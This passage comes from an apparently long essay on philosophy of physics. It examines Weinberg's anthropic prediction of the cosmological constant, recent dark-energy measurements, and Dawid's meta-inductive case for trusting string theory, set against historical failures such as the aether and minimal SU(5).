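where ρ<sub>V</sub> is the vacuum energy density, ρ<sub>R</sub> the average density of matter when the first atoms formed, and δ<sub>R</sub> the fraction by which the region was denser than average at that time. Matter was then about a billion times denser than it is now. A region with an excess of 0.66 per cent could therefore collapse only if the vacuum energy was less than about 200 times the present density of matter. At the value that astronomers later measured, an excess of 0.15 per cent is enough.

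The most distant galaxies known in 2000 lead to a similar limit. Their light had been stretched sixfold by the time it reached Earth, so when it set out, matter was 6<sup>3</sup>, or 216, times as dense as today. Since galaxies already existed then, the vacuum energy density cannot have been much larger than the density of matter at that time. Weinberg considered a limit of about 200 times today's matter density a great improvement on an error of 120 orders of magnitude, but still not good enough.

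Weinberg compared the argument to an explanation of the Earth's distance from the Sun. Johannes Kepler tried to derive the sizes of the planets' orbits from geometry, but they turned out to be historical accidents. We find the Earth at the right distance for liquid water because we wouldn't be here otherwise. This would be a poor explanation if the Earth were the only planet, and Weinberg's explanation of Λ likewise requires a very large number of subuniverses.

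### From a bound to a distribution

Most observers should not live where galaxies can only just form. Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg (1998), in *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant*, therefore calculated how often astronomers throughout all the subuniverses would measure each value:

$$P_{\text{obs}}(\rho_V)=\frac{A(\rho_V)\,P(\rho_V)}{\int_0^\infty A(\rho)\,P(\rho)\,d\rho}$$

*P* is the prior, which describes how common each value is before anyone considers observers, and *A* is the average number of astronomers in a subuniverse with that value.

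Martel and colleagues assumed a flat prior, in which equal ranges of ρ<sub>V</sub> are equally common. The range that allows galaxies is tiny compared with the energies of particle physics, and a smooth distribution hardly changes over such a small interval. A distribution with a peak or a gap at zero would be an exception, but they knew of nothing in fundamental physics that makes zero special. They compared this to temperatures in Antarctic ice, which should neither cluster around zero degrees Fahrenheit nor avoid it.

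They used the fraction of matter that ends up in galaxies as a proxy for the number of astronomers. With a flat prior and equal weight for every value up to 200 times the density of matter, a value of 2.3 or less would have a probability of only about 1 per cent. Weighting by the galaxy fraction raises that probability considerably, because values near the limit allow few galaxies and so count for less.

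Martel and colleagues found that 90 per cent of astronomers across the multiverse would measure a cosmological constant between 0.02 and 3.7 times the average. They also said in advance that if the actual value was more than two orders of magnitude below the average, they "would have to conclude that the anthropic arguments used here do not explain" its smallness. By their formula, about 3 per cent of astronomers would measure a value that low even if this kind of multiverse existed.

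The risk was real, because the argument had already seemed to fail once. Galaxy counts in 1986 suggested that vacuum energy made up about a tenth of the universe's energy, and possibly none. According to *Naturalness* (2022), Weinberg acknowledged at the time that observer selection could not explain such a small value, though he discussed possible problems with the measurement. In *Living in the Multiverse* (2005), Weinberg recalls that the editor of the *Astrophysical Journal* objected to papers on the subject, and that the three physicists therefore had to present theirs as a strong argument for abandoning the explanation if Λ proved too small.

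### The supernova result

Later in 1998 two teams announced measurements of type Ia supernovae, exploding stars whose true brightness astronomers can estimate. The distant ones were fainter, and so farther away, than they would be if gravity were slowing the universe's expansion. The expansion was accelerating, and the vacuum energy density was about 2.3 times that of matter.

Martel and colleagues' method gave a probability of between 5 and 12 per cent for a value this small. In 2005 Weinberg repeated the calculation with better data and obtained 15.6 per cent, with a median of 13.3 times the density of matter. The result depends on how large a clump of matter must be to hold on to the heavy elements its first stars produce. Halving this minimum radius lowered the probability to 7.2 per cent.

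The observed value was therefore rather low but not implausible, and physicists who thought Λ was zero had been wrong. According to Smolin, Rafael Sorkin also correctly predicted Λ's order of magnitude, using causal set theory, an approach to quantum gravity in which spacetime consists of separate points. The supernova observations therefore cannot strongly favour Weinberg's explanation over Sorkin's.

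### Where the range of values comes from

Weinberg had only a few speculative theories in which Λ could vary. In 2000 Raphael Bousso and Joseph Polchinski showed how string theory could allow many values of Λ. The curled-up dimensions can have tens or hundreds of holes, and a field similar to magnetism can thread each hole with a whole number of units of flux. Each combination of fluxes gives a different vacuum energy. With 500 holes and ten possible flux values for each, there would be 10<sup>500</sup> combinations.

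The number of possible values has to be enormous because they must be closely spaced. If 10<sup>500</sup> values are spread evenly up to the Planck density, about 10<sup>380</sup> of them are as small as the measured one. With only 10<sup>100</sup> values, probably none would be that small.

Bousso and Polchinski had not shown that the extra dimensions would keep their size and shape. In 2003 Shamit Kachru, Renata Kallosh, Andrei Linde and Sandip Trivedi, known together as KKLT, described a way to hold the size and shape fixed and still have a positive vacuum energy. Such a universe would decay, but only after an extremely long time. Sujay Ashok and Michael Douglas estimated that the landscape contains 10<sup>100</sup> to 10<sup>500</sup> possible vacua.

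The explanation also needs a process that makes these possible vacua real. The usual candidate is eternal inflation, in which a very rapid expansion of space never ends everywhere at once. It keeps producing new regions, which can settle into different vacua. Observations support inflation in general, but some versions are not eternal, and nobody can observe the other regions.

Weinberg did not think this ruled the idea out, since accepted theories also contain things that nobody will ever observe. In his view, a theory needs only enough successful tests to justify confidence in the rest. This standard is reasonable, and general relativity meets it through many precise tests, but string theory has passed none of that kind. Linde had said he would bet his own life on the multiverse, and the astronomer Martin Rees had offered his dog's. Weinberg, who was not very confident either, joked that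 he would bet Linde's life and the dog's.

### What could count against typicality

A prediction that observers should be typical does not strictly rule out any value below the bound. Vilenkin replies in *Anthropic predictions* that scientists can still reject it at a stated confidence level, as they do with other statistical predictions. This is a fair answer to the charge that the argument is unfalsifiable, and Martel and colleagues had already named such a level. But particle physicists who see a 2σ result can collect more data. Cosmologists have only one universe to observe, so if they reject a true theory at the 5 per cent level, as they would one time in twenty, they cannot correct the mistake with more data.

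A successful prediction supports the multiverse less strongly than a failed one would count against it. Martel and colleagues acknowledged that observing a likely value would support the existence of other subuniverses but could not confirm it. Bousso's *TASI Lectures on the Cosmological Constant* (2007) points out that even if the observed value is a thousand times smaller than expected, that is a far smaller mismatch than 10<sup>123</sup>. This comparison favours the multiverse over a single universe whose constant was set at random. But most physicists had assumed that an unknown law fixed Λ. Nobody knows how probable the observed value is on that assumption, so the most important likelihood ratio, between the multiverse and such a law, cannot be calculated.

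Smolin's *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* argues that Weinberg's bound has nothing to do with observers. Astronomers can deduce that Λ is not too large just from seeing that the universe is full of galaxies. A robot or a disembodied spirit could make the same deduction. If Λ had turned out far above the bound, physicists would have looked for a mistake in their account of galaxy formation and learned nothing about other universes.

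Smolin is right that the bound by itself is no evidence for a multiverse, because anyone who accepts that galaxies exist must expect Λ to satisfy it. Defenders of the multiverse can answer that it is meant to explain why Λ satisfies the bound. Similarly, the oceans are enough to show that the Earth is at a suitable distance from the Sun, but the existence of countless other planets makes this unsurprising. In Weinberg's case, observer selection gives a possible explanation of why Λ satisfies the bound, but the evidence for a multiverse has to come from how far below the bound Λ lies.

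Smolin objects to this part because people are typical of some groups and not of others. Few live in the largest city on Earth, for example. The probability of the observed Λ therefore depends on which universes one counts. Martel and colleagues held every other constant fixed, but if the initial unevenness of matter also varies, denser clumps can form galaxies despite a larger Λ. Smolin cites a calculation in which the probability then drops from about 10 per cent to about one in ten thousand.

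Weinberg, following Garriga and Vilenkin, answers that the existence of observers constrains Λ divided by the cube of the unevenness, and that the prediction for this ratio survives. This is correct, but the smallness of Λ is only partly explained until someone explains why the unevenness is so small.

### The measure problem

The calculation also assumes that observers can be counted. Eternal inflation produces infinitely many subuniverses, each of which may be infinite, and fractions of an infinite set depend on the order of counting. For example, half of the whole numbers are even when listed in their usual order, but listing two odd numbers for each even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on) still includes every number and makes a third of them even. Physicists call such a counting rule a "measure". De Simone, Guth and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor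 cutoff measure*, note that the predicted distribution of Λ depends on the choice of measure.

Barnes and colleagues compared three measures:

- **Mass-weighted.** A given amount of matter is equally likely to be in a region with any value of Λ. Martel and colleagues in effect did the same.
- **Causal patch.** Only observers close enough to affect a chosen point at some later time count. A large Λ shrinks this region, so the measure favours small values.
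- **Causal diamond.** Observers must also be close enough for light from that point to have reached them since the Big Bang.

The observed Λ is unusually small under the mass-weighted measure and somewhat larger than most observers would find under the causal patch. *Anthropic Origin of the Neutrino Mass from Cooling Failure (2015)* uses the cosmological constant to illustrate the causal patch's advantages over other measures. Barnes and colleagues insist that giving the right answer is not a legitimate reason to choose a measure, since a suitable measure can make any value of Λ practically certain.

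The causal patch came from a puzzle about whether black holes copy information, which gives it some independent support. But Sorini and colleagues find the motivation obscure, because galaxies on opposite sides of the sky may never have been able to affect each other, yet both could contain observers. Until theorists can derive the measure from the theory, a failed prediction may refute only the measure.

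### Later calculations

Barnes and colleagues replaced the simple model of collapsing spheres with EAGLE, a computer simulation that follows gas, stars and black holes. They ran it with values of Λ from zero to 300 times the observed one. In our universe, star formation peaked about 3.5 billion years after the Big Bang, before the expansion began to accelerate. A tenfold increase in Λ therefore makes little difference to star formation, and the number of stars falls substantially only at about thirty times the observed value. Because Λ has a weaker effect on stars, large values are more likely to be observed, so ours looks less typical.

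Sorini and colleagues used equations instead of a simulation, which let them follow star formation indefinitely into the future and consider values of Λ up to 100,000 times the observed one. In their model, at most about 27 per cent of ordinary matter ever turns into stars, and this share falls below 5 per cent only when Λ is more than 100 times the observed value. They found a 0.5 per cent probability of a value as small as the one we observe.

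They compare this with two other studies. Oh and colleagues (2022) ran simulations with the Enzo code, and Sudoh and colleagues (2017) counted the stars that exist 15 billion years after the Big Bang. All the results below except the last assume a flat prior on Λ.

| Calculation | Median Λ (observed = 1) | Probability of a value no larger than observed |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsing spheres (2005) | 5.8 | 15.6% |
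| Stars at 15 billion years (2017) | 9.1 to 12 | 6.7% to 9.7% |
| EAGLE, mass-weighted (2018) | 45 to 59 | 1.9% to 2.5% |
| EAGLE, causal patch (2018) | 0.07 to 0.34 | 86% to 93% |
| EAGLE, causal diamond (2018) | 0.17 to 0.65 | 73% to 90% |
| Enzo (2022) | 8.0 | 12.9% |
| Analytic model (2024) | 539 | 0.5% |
| Analytic model, flat in vacuum energy scale (2024) | 2.8 | 39% |

The last row uses a prior in which equal ranges of *E*, rather than of *E*<sup>4</sup>, are equally common, which favours small values of Λ. Sorini and colleagues know of no good reason to adopt this prior, and warn against choosing one to rescue the result. Garriga and Vilenkin had questioned the flat prior for a different reason in 1999. They gave an example in which a slowly changing field sets Λ and the prior varies considerably even within the narrow range of Λ that allows galaxies. Weinberg replied that the prior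 remains flat for a large class of such fields.

A median of 539 puts the observed value more than two orders of magnitude below the average, and Martel and colleagues said that such a result would defeat their argument. The new model may be wrong, because it does not separately include the energy that large black holes release into their galaxies. That energy could suppress star formation most where Λ is large, which would raise the probability. A limit on how long stars can continue to form would lower it.

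Sorini and colleagues conclude that either there is no multiverse, or other constants vary along with Λ, or some of the assumptions are wrong. Defenders can therefore keep the multiverse and change the ensemble, but they need an independent reason for the change. Without one, they would be reinterpreting the theory to rescue it from refutation, as Popper accused Marx's followers of doing.

### Whether dark energy is constant

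All these calculations treat the cause of the acceleration, which astronomers call dark energy, as a constant. They describe it by *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density in units where *c* is 1. A cosmological constant has a *w* of exactly −1. To look for changes, they usually fit the formula

$$w(a)=w_0+w_a(1-a)$$

where *a* is the size of the universe relative to today, *w*<sub>0</sub> is the present value of *w*, and *w*<sub>a</sub> is zero if *w* has never changed.

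The main evidence for a change comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe left a preferred distance between galaxies, and DESI measures how large this distance appears at different times in cosmic history. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026) reviews the results. In 2024, about 1,500 supernovae from another project, the Dark Energy Survey, combined with other data, gave a hint of a change at 2.5σ. In 2025, DESI published measurements of 14 million galaxies which, combined with those supernovae and the radiation left over from the Big Bang, were inconsistent with a constant at 4.2σ.

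This is below the 5σ that particle physicists require, and different combinations of data give different results. *Beyond j=1* (2026) puts most of them at roughly 3 to 4σ and warns that they are not independent, so together they are not much stronger evidence than one alone. In September 2026 astronomers released a catalogue of 2,884 supernovae, which *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) reported as further evidence of change. But *For nearly three decades, standard cosmology has treated dark energy* (Space Daily, 2026) notes that the supernovae alone showed no change and that the Bayesian evidence from the combined data was weak. The two extra parameters in *w* allow a better fit to almost any data, and a Bayesian comparison accounts for this.

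Astronomers remain divided over the result. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told Schilling that she was "very convinced" by it (Schilling 2026, *Dark energy could be fading*). DESI has now recorded 47 million galaxies and quasars, so a much stronger test is under way.

If dark energy is changing, it is not simply the energy of a settled vacuum. It could instead be the slowly falling energy of a scalar field, which has a value but no direction at each point in space. This would not refute Weinberg's argument, which assumes only that the energy density stays roughly constant while galaxies form. Such an argument would still be needed because, as Weinberg points out, these fields also require a finely tuned energy to match the density of matter today.

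The result matters more for a dispute among string theorists. Cumrun Vafa uses the word "swampland" for theories that look consistent at low energies but cannot be part of any theory of quantum gravity. In 2018 Vafa and three colleagues conjectured that the energy *V* of any scalar field φ in string theory must satisfy

$$\left|\frac{dV}{d\phi}\right|\ge\frac{c\,V}{M}$$

where *M* is about a fifth of the Planck scale and *c* is now a number not far from 1, rather than the speed of light. A positive cosmological constant requires a field at rest where the slope is zero, so the conjecture rules it out. It also rules out the vacua that KKLT described, which would leave Weinberg's argument without the supply of values that string theory seemed to offer. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and defenders of those vacua reject it.

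The swampland conjecture is a rare case in which a claim about string theory rules out something astronomers can look for, and it appeared six years before DESI's first results. How much it rules out depends on *c*. In a simple model where *V* falls exponentially, *w* settles at −1 + *c*<sup>2</sup>/3 once the field dominates the universe. This is −0.67 if *c* is 1 but −0.997 if *c* is 0.1, which astronomers could hardly distinguish from a cosmological constant. DESI's best fits put *w* below −1 in the past, which no ordinary scalar field can produce, though this may only mean that the fitting formula is too crude.

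A confirmed change in dark energy would favor the conjecture over KKLT, but it would do little to show that string theory is right. Bharat Ratra and James Peebles proposed a changing field of this kind in 1988 without relying on string theory.

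## Whether past successes justify trust in untested theories

String theory has no confirmed predictions, but it grew out of particle physics, a field whose theories have often proved right. Dawid treats this record as a reason to trust string theory before anyone can test it. His other two arguments also rely on this record. Much of the case for non-empirical assessment therefore depends on how often past theories succeeded and on which theories should be counted.

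### The meta-inductive argument

Dawid's meta-inductive argument has two steps:

1. In a given research field, past theories that satisfied certain conditions have tended to be viable, meaning that their predictions agreed with later experiments.
2. A new theory in that field satisfies the same conditions, so this record makes it more likely to be viable.

One condition for trusting an untested theory is that a long search has found no satisfactory rival. In an interview for Stockholm University's *To trust or not to trust theories in contemporary cosmology*, Dawid adds that the theory should explain more than its inventors built it to explain. He thinks that in high-energy physics, meeting both conditions has been a good sign that a theory would succeed.

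The no-alternatives argument depends on the record of past successes because physicists may fail to find alternatives to a theory even when they exist. If physicists had often missed such alternatives, some of the alternatives would have been right, and the theories that physicists trusted would often have failed when tested.

Suppose that theories without known rivals succeed 80 per cent of the time if physicists usually find the rivals that exist, and 30 per cent of the time if physicists often miss them. Four successes out of four then have a probability of 0.41 in the first case and 0.008 in the second. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely should become 98 per cent sure that physicists usually find the rivals. But if the record also contains five failures, that figure drops to about 9 per cent. The strength of the no-alternatives argument therefore depends largely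 on whether physicists count failures as well as successes.

### Counting successes and failures

Particle physicists have predicted several particles that experimenters later found. Paul Dirac's equation for the electron implied the existence of the positron, which Carl Anderson found in 1932. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino in 1930 to account for energy that seemed to vanish in radioactive decays, and Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected it in 1956. Experimenters at CERN found the W and Z bosons in 1983. Those at Fermilab found the top quark in 1995, 22 years after theorists first proposed a third pair of quarks.

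Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a simple rule for turning such a list into a probability. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the probability that the next case succeeds is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

The rule assumes that every success rate was equally likely to begin with and that the cases are alike in all relevant respects. If the W and Z count as one case, the list above contains four successes in four cases, and the rule gives 5/6, or 0.83.

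The historian of science Helge Kragh has studied theories that a list like this leaves out. For example, Kragh (2017), in *Fundamental Theories and Epistemic Shifts*, describes the 1867 proposal by William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, that atoms were permanent vortex rings, like smoke rings, in a fluid that filled all of space. For about two decades, a group of mostly British physicists applied the idea to spectral lines, gases, chemical bonds and even gravity. They found suggestive resemblances but no quantitative confirmation.

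The vortex theory attracted physicists because of its purity. James Clerk Maxwell admired how the laws of fluid motion fixed all of an atom's properties once the ring was moving, and Oliver Lodge felt that the theory almost "deserves to be true". Peter Tait, Thomson's collaborator, thought that the mathematics might occupy Europe's best mathematicians for two or three generations. Nobody ever refuted the theory decisively. Kragh points out that if chlorine had had a different spectrum and atomic weight, vortex theorists could have accommodated those too. He illustrates the resemblance to string theory by quoting a passage in which the string theorist Edward Witten looks forward to string theory's final form. With "string" changed to "vortex", as Kragh presents it, the passage could almost pass for Victorian. Kragh doesn't claim that the two theories are alike in substance, and he notes that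 string theory is a far larger enterprise.

Four other theories are candidates for the list of failures:

- **The luminiferous aether.** Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light, being a wave, needed a medium to travel through. They developed increasingly elaborate accounts of this aether until Einstein made it unnecessary in 1905.
- **Eddington's fundamental theory.** In the 1930s Arthur Eddington tried to derive the constants of nature by pure reasoning, including the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's. When measurements disagreed with his values, he blamed the measurements.
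- **Steady-state cosmology.** In 1948 Fred Hoyle, Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold proposed that the universe looks the same at all times, with new matter appearing as it expands. Kragh (2012), in *Criteria of Science, Cosmology, and Lessons of History*, reports that Bondi and Gold preferred it for being simpler and more predictive than its rivals. It gave definite values for the density of matter and the average age of galaxies, and astronomers had refuted it by the end of the 1960s.
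- **Minimal SU(5) unification.** In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow combined the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces in the simplest way available. Their theory implied that protons decay, with an average lifetime of at most about 10<sup>31</sup> years. A few thousand tonnes of water contain some 10<sup>33</sup> protons, so about a hundred should decay each year. Detectors in Ohio and Japan found none in the 1980s.

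With the vortex atom, that makes five failures. The record is now four successes in nine, and Laplace's rule gives 5/11, or 0.45.

These counts are only illustrative. As the table shows, they depend heavily on the reference class, which is the set of past theories that someone counts as similar. Other choices of reference class are just as easy to defend.

| Reference class | Successes | Failures | Estimate |
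|---|---|---|---|
| The four confirmed predictions | 4 | 0 | 0.83 |
| The same, with the five failures | 4 | 5 | 0.45 |
| Also adding the Higgs boson, gravitational waves and superpartners at the LHC | 6 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Particle physics since 1930 (the four and SU(5)) | 4 | 1 | 0.71 |
| All nine, with the W, Z and top quark as one success of the Standard Model | 3 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Attempts to explain all of physics (vortex atoms and Eddington) | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |

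String theory belongs with particle physics because of its methods, but also in the last row because of its ambition. Laplace's rule does not help us choose between these two classifications.

### Who decides which theories belong

Kragh recalls a 1980s project in which historians and philosophers tested general rules about scientific change against sixteen historical cases, from Copernicus to the electroweak theory. One rule was that scientists judge a theory by its ability to solve problems it was not invented to solve, which is close to Dawid's unexpected-explanation argument. Kragh thinks the project failed, partly because its organisers chose the cases rather arbitrarily and would have reached a different result with others. Gold had been more sceptical in 1956, when he compared arguing from historical analogies to forecasting the next game of roulette. Kragh finds this too cynical,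 but agrees that past regularities are not guaranteed to continue.

Dawid's principled answer is that only theories that satisfy the same conditions as the new one should count. This rule excludes several of the failures. Steady-state cosmology always had a serious rival in the expanding universe of general relativity. Physicists knew of ways to unify the forces other than minimal SU(5), and some allowed protons to live longer. Eddington convinced few of his colleagues.

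Applied evenly, however, the requirement also excludes some successes. Niels Bohr proposed, as an alternative to the neutrino, that energy might not be conserved in radioactive decay. Theorists built models without a top quark, and technicolor was a rival to the Higgs boson for decades. Dawid can call these rivals unsatisfactory, but that is easier now that experiments have ruled them out. The aether, meanwhile, meets the requirement rather well, since hardly any physicist in 1880 could imagine light waves without a medium.

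Dawid could still exclude the aether because it predates modern particle physics. This is reasonable if physicists have since become better at finding rival theories, but the recent record is short and its successes are not independent. The W, the Z, the top quark and the Higgs boson all belong to the Standard Model, so their discoveries may show only that physicists were right about one very good theory.

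It is also unclear whether physicists relied on these arguments in the way Dawid supposes. Ruiz de Olano, in *Confirmation, or Pursuit-Worthiness?*, examines a theory of the strong force that J. J. Sakurai published in 1960. Sakurai could not derive quantitative predictions from it, so he stressed that it shed light on problems it was not designed to solve. But he admitted that the theory had serious flaws and could not be right as it stood, so he was arguing that it was worth pursuing, not that it should be accepted. If other physicists used such arguments in the same way, their later successes show that the arguments were good at picking out ideas worth developing, but not that an untested theory picked out in this way is probably viable.

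### Forgotten failures

Even a fair count of past successes and failures would probably be too favourable, because physicists remember successful theories better than unsuccessful ones. Kragh makes this point about the principle that whatever the laws of physics permit must exist, which helped lead physicists to the positron. He says that for every success of this principle there was a failure, but that the successes are better known because "history is written by the victors".

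Suppose physicists propose twenty bold theories and five succeed. Laplace's rule gives the next one a 6/22, or 0.27, probability of success. If textbooks mention all five successes but only three of the fifteen failures, a reader who applies the same rule to the textbook cases gets 6/10, or 0.60.

Nowry (2024), in *The Shortcomings of Extra-Empirical Justifications for String Theory*, suspects that this has happened in particle physics. In the field's early years theorists proposed many ideas that experimenters soon refuted, and few people now remember them. Nowry also accuses Dawid of neglecting the base rate, which here is the share of all new theories that succeed. In Nowry's example, 10 per cent of theories succeed. All of these lack rivals and explain more than expected, but so do 25 per cent of the theories that fail. A theory with both features then has a probability of success of

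$$\frac{1\times0.10}{1\times0.10+0.25\times0.90}\approx0.31$$

Nowry invented these figures, and the result is sensitive to them. If only 5 per cent of failed theories had both features, the probability would be 0.69. Dawid also commits no fallacy if he counts how many of the theories with both features succeeded. But he then needs to know how many theories with both features failed, and those are most likely to have been forgotten.

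### The aether as a parallel

Nowry's main historical case is the aether. He imagines worlds in which experiments on light stopped at some point in the nineteenth century, and argues that physicists there could have used Dawid's arguments to endorse whichever version of the aether was then current. In one of these worlds, they would have settled on Augustin Fresnel's version, in which moving glass or water partly drags the aether along. The amount of drag depended on the light's colour, so the theory seemed to require a separate aether for every colour.

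Nowry notes that Dawid concedes that the aether theories owed their success to their wave equation and that the aether itself was a mistake. But Dawid thinks string theory is too tightly connected for physicists to keep one part and discard another. Nowry replies that the aether seemed just as inseparable from the rest of the theory until Einstein separated it.

The history of the aether is a good reason to distrust physicists' sense of which parts of a theory are indispensable. Whether it is a counterexample to Dawid depends on what counts as success. He asks only that a theory's predictions agree with the data, and Hendrik Lorentz's final version of the aether theory made the same predictions as Einstein's. By that standard it succeeded, while Fresnel's account failed. *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction* (2025) describes a similar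 split among philosophers, who reach opposite conclusions by reasoning in the same way from the same history. Pessimists count how many of the things past theories described turned out to exist, whereas an optimist can count how much of the theories' empirical content survived.

### Whether the argument is idle

The philosopher Cristin Chall objects that the meta-inductive argument adds no support for a new theory. Any successor to the Standard Model must reproduce the Standard Model's correct predictions, so physicists already take those predictions into account when they assess the successor. Citing them again as evidence about the research field counts them twice. Wolf (2023) reports in *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* that Dawid answers that the two kinds of evidence are different. The Standard Model predicts the results of collisions, but neither it nor string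 theory predicts that theories without rivals will tend to succeed.

Dawid is right that this tendency would be a separate fact that could have been otherwise. Chall's objection still has some force when the record is mostly one theory's predictions. Four confirmed particles are strong evidence for the Standard Model, but they are little more than a single observation about how often theories of this kind succeed.

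Kyle Stanford, another philosopher, draws a more pessimistic lesson from history. In a 2006 book he argued that scientists have repeatedly accepted theories without thinking of alternatives that fitted their evidence equally well and that later generations came to prefer. For example, the philosopher Larry Laudan considered it obvious that after 1840 it was irrational to believe that light consisted of particles, but in 1905 Einstein reintroduced particles of light in a form that nobody in 1840 had imagined.

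Dawid's definition of viability gives him a partial defence, because it covers only a stated range of experiments. Astronomers in 1800 had not conceived of general relativity, but almost all the Newtonian predictions they could check were correct, so they were right to trust the theory's predictions for the next few decades. The defence works best when the next experiments resemble the last ones. It offers much less to string theorists, who want to extend their trust from LHC energies to the Planck scale. In *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, Dawid (2020) maintains that his arguments are a reason to pursue alternative research programmes rather than to suppress them. This would be a sensible response to Stanford's worry, since scientists are more likely to conceive of a missing rival if some of them are looking for one.

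### Cosmic inflation and borrowed records

Cosmic inflation is a case in which physicists try to apply a record of success in one area of physics to another. Around 1980, Alexei Starobinsky and Alan Guth proposed that the very early universe briefly expanded at an enormous rate, which cosmologists usually attribute to a scalar field called the inflaton. The expansion would explain why space is nearly flat and why the radiation left over from the Big Bang has the same temperature in every direction to about one part in 100,000, even though distant regions should never have been in contact. Cosmologists then found that quantum fluctuations in the inflaton could have produced the slight unevenness from which galaxies grew, and later measurements matched the pattern cosmologists had predicted.

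Inflation cannot be tested directly, because it probably took place at energies of around 10<sup>15</sup> GeV. Dawid and the philosopher Casey McCoy therefore turn to non-empirical assessment. Inflation combines a scalar field with general relativity, and they argue that particle physicists have a good record with scalar fields, such as the Higgs field, and that cosmologists have a good record of applying general relativity far beyond the scales where anyone had tested it.

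Wolf grants that inflation has explained more than its inventors intended. But he thinks it is too early to say that inflation has no alternatives, since some cosmologists are developing models in which the universe contracted before it expanded. Inflation is also more a framework than a single theory. One survey lists 74 versions with a single field. The Planck satellite found no signs of gravitational waves from the early universe, which has counted against many of the simplest versions.

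Wolf's main objection is that existing theories implied or needed the ideas behind the most impressive past successes, but they neither imply nor need inflation. General relativity implied gravitational waves and an evolving universe, so anyone who trusted the theory had to expect both. The Higgs mechanism was not a consequence of established theory, but the Standard Model could not account for the masses of particles without it. The Big Bang model agrees with observations without inflation if the universe began very uniform and nearly flat. Cosmologists find that starting point suspiciously special, but it contradicts nothing they know. Wolf concludes that inflation's explanatory merits are a reason to pursue it rather than to believe it. He adds that the case for inflation would become much stronger if cosmologists detected gravitational waves from the early universe with properties that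 only inflation could produce.

Wolf's distinction also separates the successes from the failures on the earlier list better than the search for rivals does. The positron followed from Dirac's equation. Pauli needed the neutrino to preserve conservation of energy, Fermi's theory broke down without something like the W, and the electroweak theory would have been inconsistent without a partner for the bottom quark. Nothing that physicists had already tested required vortex atoms, Eddington's numerology, a steady-state universe or minimal SU(5). The aether is the exception, because physicists wrongly believed that the wave theory of light required it. Physicists can also see what was required more easily once the results are in. The distinction suggests limited trust in string theory. General relativity and quantum mechanics seem to require some theory that reconciles them, but nobody has shown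 that it must be a theory of strings.

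## What separated patience from unfalsifiability in the physics cases

Physicists waited for gravitational waves and for the Higgs boson and eventually found both, but a good outcome does not show that the waiting was reasonable. Nobody who had to decide in 1960 whether to go on believing in gravitational waves could consult LIGO. The cases suggest six criteria that someone could have applied at the time:

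1. Location: the theory says where its decisive test must occur, for example at what energy.
2. Interim checks: it has other consequences that experimenters can test in the meantime, and a failure would count against it.
3. Confirmed core: experiments in other domains have confirmed the principles from which the untested prediction follows.
4. Agreed derivation: the theory is complete enough for independent people to derive the same prediction.
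5. Commitment: its supporters say in advance what would count against it, and keep to that.
6. Approach: the means of testing are getting closer to the required scale.

Many of the entries below are matters of judgement.

| Case | Location | Interim checks | Confirmed core | Agreed derivation | Commitment | Approach | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational waves in 1960 | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | No | Found in 2015 |
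| Gravitational waves in 1990 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Found in 2015 |
| Higgs boson in 1990 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Found in 2012 |
| Superpartners in 2010 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Not found |
| WIMPs in 2010 | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | Not found |
| Multiverse explanation of Λ | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No decisive test |
| String theory | No | No | No | No | No | No | No decisive test |

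The criteria come from these cases, so the table cannot be used to confirm them. Counting how many criteria each case meets in it would also be misleading. Gravitational waves fully met only one criterion in 1960 and turned out to exist, whereas superpartners met three in 2010 and have not been found. General relativity had a confirmed core in 1960, which supersymmetry has never had. String theory meets none of the six criteria but is falsifiable in Popper's sense, because a collider that reached the Planck scale could refute it.

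### Where the test lies and how fast it is getting closer

The Higgs boson is the clearest case of physicists knowing where to look, because collisions between W bosons had to reveal something new by about 1 TeV. String theory has no such limit, since the length of a string is a free parameter. Knowing where to look limits how long people can go on believing a wrong theory, though it does not make the theory more likely to be right. Minimal SU(5) unification set a maximum lifetime for the proton, so detectors could refute it in the 1980s. Waiting can also be reasonable without such a limit, as it was during LIGO's first eight years without a detection, when nobody knew how often mergers happen.

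When Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, no instrument was approaching the sensitivity needed to detect them. Detectors became steadily more sensitive after Weber's first attempts, so physicists could see that a test was getting closer. WIMP detectors improved even faster but have not found a WIMP. Progress towards a test, or the lack of it, is therefore not evidence of whether there is anything to find.

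For string theory, the gap is hardly closing. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, cites an estimate that a collider built with current technology would have to measure about 10<sup>10</sup> metres to reach the Planck scale, 26 times the distance to the Moon. According to King (2025), in *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models*, CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider could reach 100 TeV in the mid-2070s. That would be a sevenfold increase in about fifty years. At that pace, reaching the Planck scale would take roughly 900 years, three times as long as Tajik and colleagues expected from the longer historical record.

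### Interim checks and a confirmed core

The binary pulsar provided a demanding interim test of general relativity decades before LIGO detected gravitational waves. String theory has no comparable test, since few string theorists would give it up if the dark dimension did not exist.

Supersymmetry shows that passing an interim check may not be enough. The Higgs boson's mass was below the minimal version's limit of about 135 GeV, whereas earlier evidence had left a range of roughly 114 to 200 GeV under the standard theory. If every mass in that range was equally likely, about a quarter of the probability lay below 135 GeV, so the measurement multiplied the odds on minimal supersymmetry, relative to the standard theory, by about four. But the LHC then found no superpartners. For a physicist who had given it an 80 per cent chance of finding them if they existed, that result divided the odds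 by five. Even this calculation overstates the case for supersymmetry, because a Higgs mass of 125 GeV already required heavier top squarks than naturalness favoured.

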